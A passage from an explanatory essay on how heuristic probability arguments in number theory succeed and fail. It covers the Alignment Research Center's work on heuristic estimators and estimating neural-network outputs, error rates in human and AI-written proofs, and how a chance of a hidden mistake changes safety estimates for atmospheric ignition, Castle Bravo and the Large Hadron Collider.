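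The calculation for the other two equations is similar. For cubes, the gaps between powers are about 3c², which gives about 0.3/a. For a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, there are about a²/2 ways to choose the two smaller numbers, which gives about 0.1/a.

| Equation | Expected solutions for each a | Predicted total | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ | 0.2/a² | finite, probably none | none |
| a³ + b³ = c³ | 0.3/a | infinite, very sparse | none |
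| a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ | 0.1/a | infinite, very sparse | infinitely many |

The totals differ because the sum of 1/a² is finite, as in Euler's problem, while the sum of 1/a grows without limit, though only as fast as ln a.

For the first equation, Christiano and colleagues start from a 2.8 per cent chance that a solution exists. The smallest a for which there is a fourth power in the right range is 6, where the power is 7⁴. Since 7⁴ − 6⁴ = 1,105 lies between 5⁴ and 6⁴, this case gives no solution, and the chance falls to 2.3 per cent. (The paper mistakenly places the difference between 4⁴ and 5⁴, but this does not affect the result.) Multiplying a solution by a constant gives another solution, so only numbers without a common factor count as new chances, which lowers the figure to 1.4 per cent. Correcting for the uneven spacing of the powers and for their remainders on division by 5 raises it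 to 2.2 per cent. Checking a modest number of further cases brings it below 0.01 per cent. Fermat had proved centuries earlier that there are no solutions.

The other two predictions are nearly the same, and so is the early evidence. A search up to 100,000 finds no solution to either equation, although the count predicts two or three for cubes and about one for three fourth powers. Neither failure is wildly improbable. In 1769 Euler conjectured that the equation with three fourth powers had no solutions. Noam Elkies found one in 1988 and proved that there are infinitely many. Roger Frye then found the smallest:

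95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

So the count was right and Euler was wrong. For cubes the count is wrong, and a piece of algebra shows where to look for the reason. For any numbers A and B,

(A³ + 6A²B + 3AB² − B³)³ + (−A³ + 3A²B + 6AB² + B³)³ = AB(A + B)·[3(A² + AB + B²)]³

If a³ + b³ = c³, put A = a³ and B = b³. Then AB(A + B) is (abc)³, so the right side is a cube, and one solution produces another with about nine times as many digits. The count treated different values of a as independent, but any solutions would come in families. A much harder analysis shows that every large solution would come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none. Euler published a proof for cubes in 1770, though it had a gap.

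Christiano and colleagues think the cubic is unusual and that a count predicting a few sparse solutions is normally right. That may be true, but someone with only the count and the search could not have told which of the two equations was the exception.

### Cramér's random primes

In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed modeling the primes as a random set. Each whole number x above 2 goes into the set with probability 1/ln x, independently of the rest. If the random set almost certainly has some property, that is a reason to expect the primes to have it too.

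Cramér's model predicts about 455,055,600 primes below ten billion, give or take 21,000. The actual count is 455,052,511, well within that margin. The agreement is partly automatic because Cramér built the density of the primes into the model, but he didn't build in how small the error would be. The Riemann hypothesis, which nobody has proved, is roughly the claim that the error stays comparably small for the count of primes below any number N.

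The random model predicts about (ln x)² primes in a stretch of numbers of length (ln x)³ starting at x. When ln x is 1,000, that is a million primes, give or take a thousand. The relative error shrinks as x grows, so in the random set the ratio of the actual to the predicted number almost certainly tends to 1. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that this ratio does not tend to 1 for the real primes. No matter how large x gets, some stretches exceed the prediction by a fixed percentage and others fall short by a fixed percentage. For this length, his method gives an excess of only about half a per cent, but that is several times the model's margin of error when ln x is 1,000, and the multiple grows with x.

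Small primes cause the discrepancy. Let Q be the product of all the primes up to 100. Each of the 99 numbers from Q + 2 to Q + 100 shares a factor with Q, so all of them are composite. If divisibility by different primes were independent, about 12 of them would not be divisible by any of the 25 primes up to 100. The same happens after every multiple of Q. Over longer stretches the mismatch gets smaller, but it does not vanish when the length is a fixed power of the largest prime in Q. Maier compared the stretches that follow many different multiples of Q. On average, the primes spread evenly over the positions that the small primes do not rule out. Where there are more of these positions than independence would predict, some stretches must therefore contain more primes than predicted.

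Mathematicians had already corrected for small primes when counting twin primes, but they had assumed that the effect would average out over long stretches. Cramér's model also predicts that the largest gap between primes below N is about (ln N)². For N = 2⁶⁴ the predicted gap is 1,968, and the actual one is 1,550. After Maier's theorem, Andrew Granville argued that gaps should eventually exceed Cramér's prediction by at least 12 per cent. Nobody has proved either prediction, and the gaps computed so far fit Cramér's better.

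### The Mertens conjecture

Computation alone can mislead too. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so μ(6) = 1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. Let M(N) be the sum of μ(n) for n up to N. In 1897 Franz Mertens published a table up to 10,000 and conjectured that M(N) stays between −√N and √N for every N above 1. Later computations found that M(N)/√N stays between −0.6 and 0.6 for all N from 200 to 10¹⁶.

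In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture by showing that the ratio exceeds 1.06 for some N and falls below −1.009 for others. They did not find a specific counterexample, and nobody has since, although later work shows that one exists below e^(1.59 × 10⁴⁰).

If the nonzero values of μ were independent coin flips, M(N) would typically be about 0.78√N from zero and would fall outside Mertens's bounds about a fifth of the time. This model correctly predicts that the conjecture fails, but it also predicts early violations, which did not turn up. A better description is that M(N)/√N behaves like a sum of waves in ln N, one for each zero of the Riemann zeta function, and exceeds 1 only where a great many of them peak together. Checking every number up to 10¹⁶ covers values of ln N from 0 to 37, and the first violation might be at any ln N up to about 10⁴⁰.

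As with Euler's recipe, it matters which cases people check, and here they need some theory to know which ones could fail. Heuristic counts are most reliable when people have looked hard for connections, corrected for the ones they found, and tested the corrected estimate in cases where a connection they missed would show up.

### Can a program weigh heuristic arguments?

Correcting an estimate for a connection is easy once someone has pointed it out, but nobody has written down general rules for doing so. Cramér's model has no rule for when to use it. Christiano and colleagues note that if mathematicians could add any known fact about the primes to the model and treat the rest as random, they could reach any conclusion they liked by choosing which facts to add.

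"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" proposes looking for a heuristic estimator, which would take a precisely defined quantity Y and a set of arguments in a formal language, and return a best guess at Y. A proof checker such as Lean, by contrast, only accepts or rejects a purported proof. The estimator would always return a guess, even with no arguments, and it wouldn't have to find the arguments itself.

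*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and averages 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

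The 2022 paper lists what a reasonable estimator should do. Its estimate of a constant c should be c, and its estimate of aX + bY should be a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y. If an argument contains a proof that X is not negative, the estimate of X should not be negative. Adding irrelevant arguments, repeating arguments or reordering them should not change the estimate. If no argument connects X with Y, the estimate of XY should be the product of the estimates of X and Y.

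Simple rules break these conditions quickly. Suppose the program estimates each quantity as the midpoint of its proved bounds. Let A and B be unknown quantities that are each 0 or 1, and consider AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these is 1 and the rest are 0, so they add up to 1. But the proved bounds on each are 0 and 1, so the rule estimates each at ½, and the estimates add up to 2.

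A valid argument could make even a perfect estimator's estimate less accurate. If A, B and C are each 1 or −1, the default estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. Somebody who wants to mislead can choose such arguments. A correct proof settles a question regardless of any other arguments, but an estimator has to weigh all the arguments together, and its answer depends on which ones it has received. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all their conditions, and their own best attempt sometimes gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

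### Errors that nobody can predict

The 2024 paper adds another requirement, which is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could tell that its estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised it. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given the set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set taken from Π. Then one version of the requirement is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

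In the example with square roots, the estimator's initial estimate is 90. Before it sees any proof, it should also predict that its estimate after the first one will be 90. A stronger version of this requirement is that the error in one estimate should be uncorrelated with the estimator's other estimates, since it could use any such correlation to improve.

An estimator could satisfy the equation with little computation by treating questions about itself as a special case. Christiano and colleagues therefore also tried requiring the estimator's errors to average to zero over many problems and to be uncorrelated with a few simple predictors. They studied one natural problem, estimating the average product of random quantities that follow a joint bell curve. They proved that even the simplest estimator of this kind, a linear one, is as hard to compute as counting the solutions of an arbitrary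 logical puzzle, for which nobody expects a fast method. Approximate versions are sometimes feasible, so the general aim remains open even though the result rules out one exact form of the requirement.

### What the Alignment Research Center has achieved

This work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems from acting against people's intentions. Its researchers are interested in number theory because they expect formal proof to be impossible for many questions about large neural networks and want another way to check reasoning about those networks.

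People normally estimate how often a network does something by running it on random inputs, which works badly for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of an event that needs three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. Observing it would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three chances separately and multiplying them takes about three million. Multiplying is valid here only because the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be a trillion times the estimate.

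ARC conjectures that every kind of network has a "mechanistic" method that, given a suitable explanation of how a particular network of that kind works, can estimate its average output at least as accurately as sampling can in the same time. ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic", but roughly it means that the method never assumes that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with a function that is closely related to the Möbius function and equals 1 or −1 for every number. Suppose 1,000 of its values add up to −20, and we want its average up to 2³⁰. Sampling gives −20/1,000, or −0.02. A mechanistic estimate treats the other values as cancelling out, which gives −20/2³⁰, or about −0.00000002.

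ARC has solved some problems of this kind for random instances. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* lists several, including problems about random logical formulas and random regions with flat boundaries. The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to every entry, typically replacing negative numbers with zero. The task is to estimate the average output, over random inputs, of one particular network whose weights were chosen at random.

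The method of Wu and colleagues starts with the bell curve that describes the inputs and, without running any inputs through the network, works out the means, the covariances and some higher-order measures of how the entries vary together, layer by layer. It drops everything above a chosen order K, in effect presuming that no further connections matter. For a network n entries wide, the squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ. They prove that their best version needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling for the same accuracy, if the number of layers is fixed, the required accuracy is high enough and the functions between layers are polynomials. In experiments with four hidden layers of width 256, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did. It also estimated, to within 30 per cent, some probabilities that were a hundred times too small for a comparable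 amount of sampling to detect.

An early simplification leaves out higher powers of the correlation between entries in a layer. This does little harm for two different entries, which are only weakly correlated when the layer is wide. But an entry is perfectly correlated with itself, and without a correction for that case, the simplification produces an error that doesn't shrink with width. When Wu and colleagues removed the corrections from their program, the error stopped shrinking, as they had predicted from their theory.

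The result covers only a small part of the original aim. On networks with eight hidden layers and width 256, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the programs often take more wall-clock time than sampling, because nobody has optimised them for the hardware. Most importantly, useful networks are trained, and training creates the connections that the method drops. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

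The ARC researcher admits that the group doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", referring to problems of finding such structure and feeding it to an estimator. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, ARC's returning executive director says that good explanations of networks very likely exist. He puts the chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network at below 50 per cent, and the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent.

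### Should proof be optional?

The mathematician Doron Zeilberger would go further and accept heuristic evidence in place of proof. *The Method(!) of GUESS and CHECK* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2015; Shalosh B. Ekhad is Zeilberger's computer) predicts that within fifty years mathematicians will safely abandon full rigour in most of their subject. It argues that we can fully prove only relatively trivial statements, among which it counts Fermat's Last Theorem, and that for deeper results people will have to accept strong evidence or do without them.

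Their examples are about gamblers. Someone wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a coin and must never be in debt. The numbers of ways to break even after 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 tosses are 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42. Let h(t) be the series 1 + t + 2t² + 5t³ + 14t⁴ + 42t⁵ + …, and guess that it satisfies an equation of the form

h = 1 + d₁·t·h + (d₂ + d₃·t)·h²

The known numbers give five equations for the three unknowns. Their only solution is d₁ = d₂ = 0 and d₃ = 1, so h = 1 + t·h². Three equations would be enough to determine the unknowns, and the other two are tests that the guess could have failed. In this case, a short calculation also proves the guess.

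When the gambler can instead lose one dollar, lose two or win three, the computer finds a rule in which each number depends on the previous twenty, with very complicated coefficients. An earlier theorem guarantees that some such rule exists, and Ekhad and Zeilberger see no point in spending far more computer time to prove that theirs is the right one. This is their best case, and it is strong because of that guarantee and because every number not used to find the rule tests it. But the argument still relies on a rigorous proof that a rule exists. When the gambler plays with two currencies, there is no such guarantee, since other mathematicians have proved that some versions have no rule of this type.

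The main objection to dropping proof is that a further argument can overturn a heuristic estimate but not a correct proof. The count for cubes gave a solution probability 1, which fell to 0 once people knew the algebra. Zeilberger could fairly answer that published proofs are sometimes wrong, as the one about the Higgs potential was, but a careful enough reader could have found the mistake in that proof without learning anything new. A heuristic argument can give the wrong answer without containing a mistake. Every step in the count for cubes followed correctly from the presumption of independence, so rereading it would never have shown that the answer was wrong until somebody discovered the algebraic connection.

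## How much can a hidden mistake change a claim that something is safe?

Published proofs sometimes contain mistakes that neither the author nor the referee noticed. In pure mathematics, such a mistake is usually a nuisance. It matters much more in an argument that a disaster is almost impossible, because the chance of a mistake in the argument can easily be larger than the estimated risk of the disaster. To judge the effect, we need to know how often accepted arguments contain mistakes and how often the conclusions of flawed ones are false.

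### A true theorem with a bad proof

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries that share a border get different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years.

Kempe used the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He removed such a country, assumed he could colour the smaller map with four colours, and tried to put the country back. This is easy if its neighbours use only three colours. If they used all four, Kempe recoloured some of the neighbours. For example, he could start from a blue neighbour, find every blue or green country connected to it through other blue and green countries, and swap the two colours throughout this chain. The colouring stays valid and the blue neighbour turns green. This frees blue for the removed country, unless the chain also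 contains the green neighbour, which would then turn blue.

In the hardest case, the missing country has five neighbours, coloured in order red, blue, red, green and yellow. A blue–green chain joins the blue neighbour to the green one, and a blue–yellow chain joins it to the yellow one. The blue–green chain separates the second red neighbour from the yellow one, so Kempe could turn that red neighbour yellow with a red–yellow swap. The blue–yellow chain separates the first red neighbour from the green one, so he could turn it green with a red–green swap. He made both swaps and coloured the missing country red.

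Each swap is valid on its own, but the walls can cross because both contain blue countries. One swap may then turn a yellow country red while the other turns the green country next to it red. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map of 25 countries on which this happens.

The four color theorem is true, so anyone who relied on it in the 1880s was right, even though the proof they had was flawed. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a long computer calculation, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005.

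In 1933 Wilhelm Grunwald published an incorrect proof of a false theorem in number theory, and other people relied on the result. George Whaples later published another incorrect proof of the same theorem. In 1948 Shianghao Wang found a counterexample, which uses the number 16. Although 16 isn't an eighth power, it leaves the same remainder as some eighth power when divided by any odd prime. The central claim of Poincaré's prize memoir was also false until he corrected it.

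### How often are published proofs wrong?

Perhaps the most pessimistic estimate comes from Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, a journal that summarises new papers. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes Richard Hamming, who recalled Boas telling him that most new results were true but the proofs were "perhaps half the time plain wrong". The essay also mentions a mathematician who estimated that about 1 per cent of papers were seriously flawed. Both figures are impressions, and Boas's is second-hand. They may be compatible, since many wrong steps are easy to repair.

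When German editors prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, they found so many errors that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them, which took her three years. According to the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, she corrected them without major changes to any theorem, except in one late paper whose main claim could not be saved. This evidence covers only one author, and nobody seems to have counted the errors.

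The essay concludes that proofs are often wrong but their results are usually right, though it describes its evidence as anecdotal. Lists of famous errors don't help much, because they omit sound proofs and unnoticed errors.

Machine checking has begun to provide better evidence. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 papers from a top journal into Lean, without the proofs. They reviewed the statements by hand and then had AI models audit them. In seven papers the audit found a missing assumption without which the theorem is false. One theorem, for instance, bounds a positive number by a multiple of log ℓ but doesn't exclude ℓ = 1, for which log ℓ is zero.

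Seven out of 50 is 14 per cent, but almost all of these slips are trivial, and an expert reader would have supplied the missing assumption without noticing. By 2 October 2026, other groups had submitted accepted formal proofs of 40 of the 50 statements, so at least 40 of the theorems are true once their assumptions are complete. The other ten may well be true too. But a formal proof can take a different route from the published one, so the 40 formal proofs don't show that the corresponding published proofs were right.

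Browning and colleagues also started with the theorems that were easiest to state in Lean, so the 50 are not a random sample. The audit also found mistakes in eleven of their own statements, which experienced people had already reviewed. Measuring a clean error rate would require a random sample, a fixed definition of an error and a method of checking that rarely misses one, and so far nobody has had all three.

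### Proofs written by AI

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 per cent of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. OpenAI described the collection as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

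A day later the company withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, partly to repair proofs and correct statements. Reports differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's account that it found them in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

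The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the collection, but a single day of checking can't establish an error rate. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and thought seven of them were relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some manuscripts are also very hard to read, and errors can last a long time in papers that experts give up on. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

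Other AI systems can do some of the checking. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes possible errors and another decides whether they are real. It found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after revision. Liu presents OSVerify as one of his own group's systems, so an independent count would be more convincing, but the result fits what Boas said about bad proofs of true theorems.

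A proof that passes such a check may still be wrong. In one test on research-level problems, a version of OSVerify built on a deliberately weak model rejected 58 per cent of the invalid proofs and at most 5 per cent of the valid ones. Suppose that 20 out of 100 new proofs are invalid. About 8 of these would pass, along with at least 76 of the valid ones, so roughly one in ten of the proofs that passed would be wrong, half the original rate.

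Reviewers can also see errors that aren't there. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier release from August 2026. They found no confirmed serious error in a main result. One reported error arose because software had dropped the bar over a symbol when extracting text from a PDF.

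A Lean proof would have exposed the sign error, but it would not have shown whether the formal statement differed from the intended one. In September 2026 OpenAI released a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines for one version of a famous problem about fluid flow. Liu reports that critics disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

Machine checking has since gone much further. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, another AI company, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines long, that he had found with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof the next day, after running several independent checkers on it. Lean has had bugs, but a bug in one checker is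 unlikely to recur in another written in a different programming language, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out.

*Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof. By contrast, people thought they understood Kempe's proof, but it was wrong.

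### Adding the chance of a mistake to the risk

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg brought such mistakes into the study of safety in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They point out that an expert who calculates a tiny risk has really calculated what the risk is if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then the full risk is

P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A)

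where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. The expert's calculation supplies only P(X|A).

Suppose an argument gives a risk of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a 10⁻³ chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be 10⁻⁴ if it were. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

The total risk, about 10⁻⁷, is about a hundred times the stated risk of 10⁻⁹. For a disaster that would kill all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths rises from 8 to about 800. Refining the calculation hardly helps, because the total would still be about 10⁻⁷ even if the stated risk fell to 10⁻¹². Halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the total.

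Mistakes also tend to matter more when they understate the risk. If the stated risk is 10⁻⁹, the true risk can be at most 10⁻⁹ lower, but it can be almost 1 higher.

The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. A flaw in a safety argument leaves people with the estimate they would make without the argument, which need not be high. After Heawood's map appeared, mathematicians still had reason to believe the four-colour theorem, since nobody had ever found a map that needed five colours. Assuming that every flawed argument means disaster ignores this kind of evidence.

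Error rates from mathematics are only a rough guide to P(not A). Ord and his coauthors distinguish flaws in the underlying theory, flaws in the model (the simplified description of the situation that the expert calculates with), and mistakes in the calculation. Referees of a mathematics paper look mainly for faulty reasoning. A safety argument about the physical world can fail in all three ways, so it is probably more likely to be flawed than a comparable theorem. It is also less clear that its conclusion would still hold if a flaw were found, because mathematicians usually try to prove things they already have reason to believe, whereas a safety team may have to defend a decision someone else has already made.

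### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb asked whether its heat could make the nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release energy, and if this heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction could spread around the world. Emil Konopinski, C. Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument against this in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded.

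They compared how fast fusion would heat a region of air with how fast its electrons would radiate energy away. Both rates are proportional to the square of the air's density, because both processes require two particles to meet. The ratio of the two rates therefore depends only on temperature. They found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, so the reaction would die out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such energies, so the report assumed a rate close to the highest that seemed physically possible. This is a good safeguard against missing data, because the conclusion also holds for any lower rate. Even so, the report ended with a warning that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, which made further work "highly desirable".

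Hamming, who was at Los Alamos, checked the arithmetic of an earlier calculation before the first test. In his account, quoted in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, he told the physicist who had asked for the check that the arithmetic seemed correct, but that he couldn't vouch for the formulas for how oxygen and nitrogen nuclei capture particles, because no one had done experiments at the energies needed. The physicist replied that he wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics. The check made an arithmetic error less likely, but it couldn't reduce the chance that the formulas were wrong.

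If the argument was sound, the risk was practically zero, so nearly all of the remaining risk was P(X|not A)·P(not A), the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed times the chance that it was flawed. Hans Bethe, who had made the early calculations, maintained that ignition was impossible. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. If we take Compton's limit and allow a 1 per cent chance that the argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below three in ten thousand.

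The report offered some support for such a low figure. The bombs of the time could not heat nearly enough air to start the process, and even with a far larger bomb, more energy would be lost as hot electrons collided with light. These obstacles would have remained even if the main comparison had contained an error. Later explosions about two thousand times as powerful as the first also failed to ignite the air, but that evidence was not available in 1945.

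### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and considered anything from 4 to 8 plausible, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

The bomb's fuel combined lithium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which splits when a neutron hits it and produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers assumed would contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7, producing helium, tritium and another neutron. The bomb therefore produced far more tritium than its designers expected, and the extra fusion released neutrons that split more of the uranium around the fuel.

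Radioactive ash fell on more than two hundred Marshall Islanders and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. One of the crew died that September. Both the mistaken yield estimate and the wind contributed to the exposure.

The designers' range of 4 to 8 megatons reflected their uncertainty within a model that left out a reaction. In the formula's terms, the chance of a yield above 8 megatons may have been very small given A, but A was false. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have helped, and neither would a formal proof that the predicted yield followed from the equations. Verified software can fail in the same way when its surroundings differ from its designers' description. An experiment that exposed lithium-7 to fast neutrons could have revealed the missing reaction.

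Castle Bravo also shows why P(not A) can't be taken from the error rate of published theorems. The bomb's designers included some of the world's best physicists and had strong reasons to get the yield right, but they were wrong by a factor of 2.5. Their error doesn't show that the calculation about the atmosphere was equally unreliable, because that calculation used a worst-case assumption for the reaction that couldn't be measured, while the bomb's designers assumed that lithium-7 would do almost nothing.

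### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva collides protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started up in 2008, critics asked whether a collision could create a microscopic black hole that would sink into the Earth and consume it. According to standard theories of gravity, the collider's energy is far too low to create one. Some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space allow it, but such a black hole should evaporate almost immediately through a process that Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974. Most physicists trust his prediction, although nobody has seen a black hole evaporate.

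The cosmic-ray argument doesn't depend on Hawking. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, mostly protons, and they have bombarded the Earth throughout its history. For a cosmic-ray proton hitting a proton at rest to match a collider whose collisions have total energy E, it needs an energy of about

E²/(2mc²)

where mc² is the energy of a proton at rest, or 0.938 × 10⁹ electronvolts. The collider's design energy is 14 × 10¹² electronvolts, so a cosmic ray needs about 10¹⁷. In 2008 a safety panel of CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least this energy have hit the Earth. The collider's planned programme involved about 10¹⁷ collisions. The Earth has therefore already survived the equivalent of more than a hundred thousand such programmes.

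The gap in this argument is a difference in speed. In the collider, two protons with opposite momenta collide, so whatever they create may be nearly at rest. If it moves at less than about 11 kilometres per second, it can't escape the Earth's gravity. When a cosmic ray hits a proton at rest, no opposite momentum cancels its own, so anything it creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and would cross the Earth in about a twentieth of a second. A charged black hole would still slow down and stop in the rock, but a neutral one might pass straight through. The Earth's survival is therefore poor evidence that slow, neutral black holes are harmless.

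Another problem with using the Earth's survival as evidence is that people can only ask the question on a planet that has survived. They would therefore find their own planet intact even if most planets like it had been destroyed.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap in 2008 by considering denser objects. A white dwarf, the burnt-out core of a star, can be as massive as the Sun but only about the size of the Earth. A black hole crossing it would meet roughly 330,000 times as much matter as one crossing the Earth, enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. Giddings and Mangano calculated that any black hole that could grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth within billions of years would destroy a white dwarf much sooner. But astronomers observe white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old. This evidence also avoids the problem with using the Earth's own survival,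 because people would still be around to notice if white dwarfs were missing.

This argument has premises too. If the most energetic cosmic rays were iron nuclei, each nucleus's energy would be split among 56 protons and neutrons. A nucleus would then need about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts to match the collider, and cosmic rays with that much energy are far rarer. A star's magnetic field could also drain energy from protons before they reach the star. Giddings and Mangano allowed for heavy nuclei and chose white dwarfs with weak fields. They added a similar argument about neutron stars, which are denser still. Because neutron stars have very strong fields, Giddings and Mangano considered black holes that cosmic rays create in a companion star and that then fly into the neutron star.

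### When several arguments agree

In the formula of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, can be tiny when there is other evidence of safety. The formula therefore doesn't imply that every flawed argument leaves a serious risk. If somebody publishes a bad proof that a new bread oven can't ignite the atmosphere, the risk is still negligible, because people have used ovens for thousands of years. A new kind of experiment has less of this other evidence, so someone has to argue that P(X|not A) is small, and that argument could be flawed as well.

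A second argument can help a lot. If two arguments each have a 10⁻³ chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 10⁻⁶. But suppose they also share a premise that has a 10⁻⁴ chance of being false. The chance that both fail is then about

10⁻⁴ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 1.01 × 10⁻⁴

which is a hundred times higher. A third argument that used the same premise would only bring it down to about 1.00 × 10⁻⁴.

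People often overestimate how independent their arguments are. The same 1954 test series included a second bomb, Castle Romeo, whose lithium was mostly lithium-7. Before Bravo, Romeo's designers had expected it to yield about 4 megatons, but it yielded 11. The predictions for Bravo and Romeo failed because of the same false assumption. In number theory, Whaples's proof of Grunwald's theorem added no real support for it, since the theorem was false.

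Repeated checks can also all miss the same mistake. Liu describes an AI-assisted proof in number theory whose early draft passed twelve rounds of checking by three leading AI systems before OSVerify found an error in it. If each round had an independent 50% chance of finding that error, all twelve would miss it only about once in 4,000 cases. More likely, the systems tended to miss the same kinds of error, or this one was very hard for all of them to detect.

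The checks on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis were better designed in this respect. Separately written checkers are unlikely to share a bug, but they would all have accepted a correct proof of the wrong statement. The communities that certified the proof therefore also confirmed that the statement it proved matched the one in Mathlib.

The collider's defenders have two main arguments that any black holes it produced would be harmless. One is that black holes evaporate, and the other is that white dwarfs survive. Suppose, with invented figures, that each argument has a 10⁻³ chance of failing. If they were independent, the chance of both failing would be 10⁻⁶. But if Hawking were wrong about evaporation, physicists would have misunderstood something about gravity or quantum theory, and their estimates of how black holes slow down and grow inside a star would be less trustworthy. The white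 dwarf argument might then have a 1 in 50 chance of failing, making the chance of both failing 2 × 10⁻⁵. For a disaster to happen, the collider would also have to produce black holes, and they would have to grow fast enough to matter.

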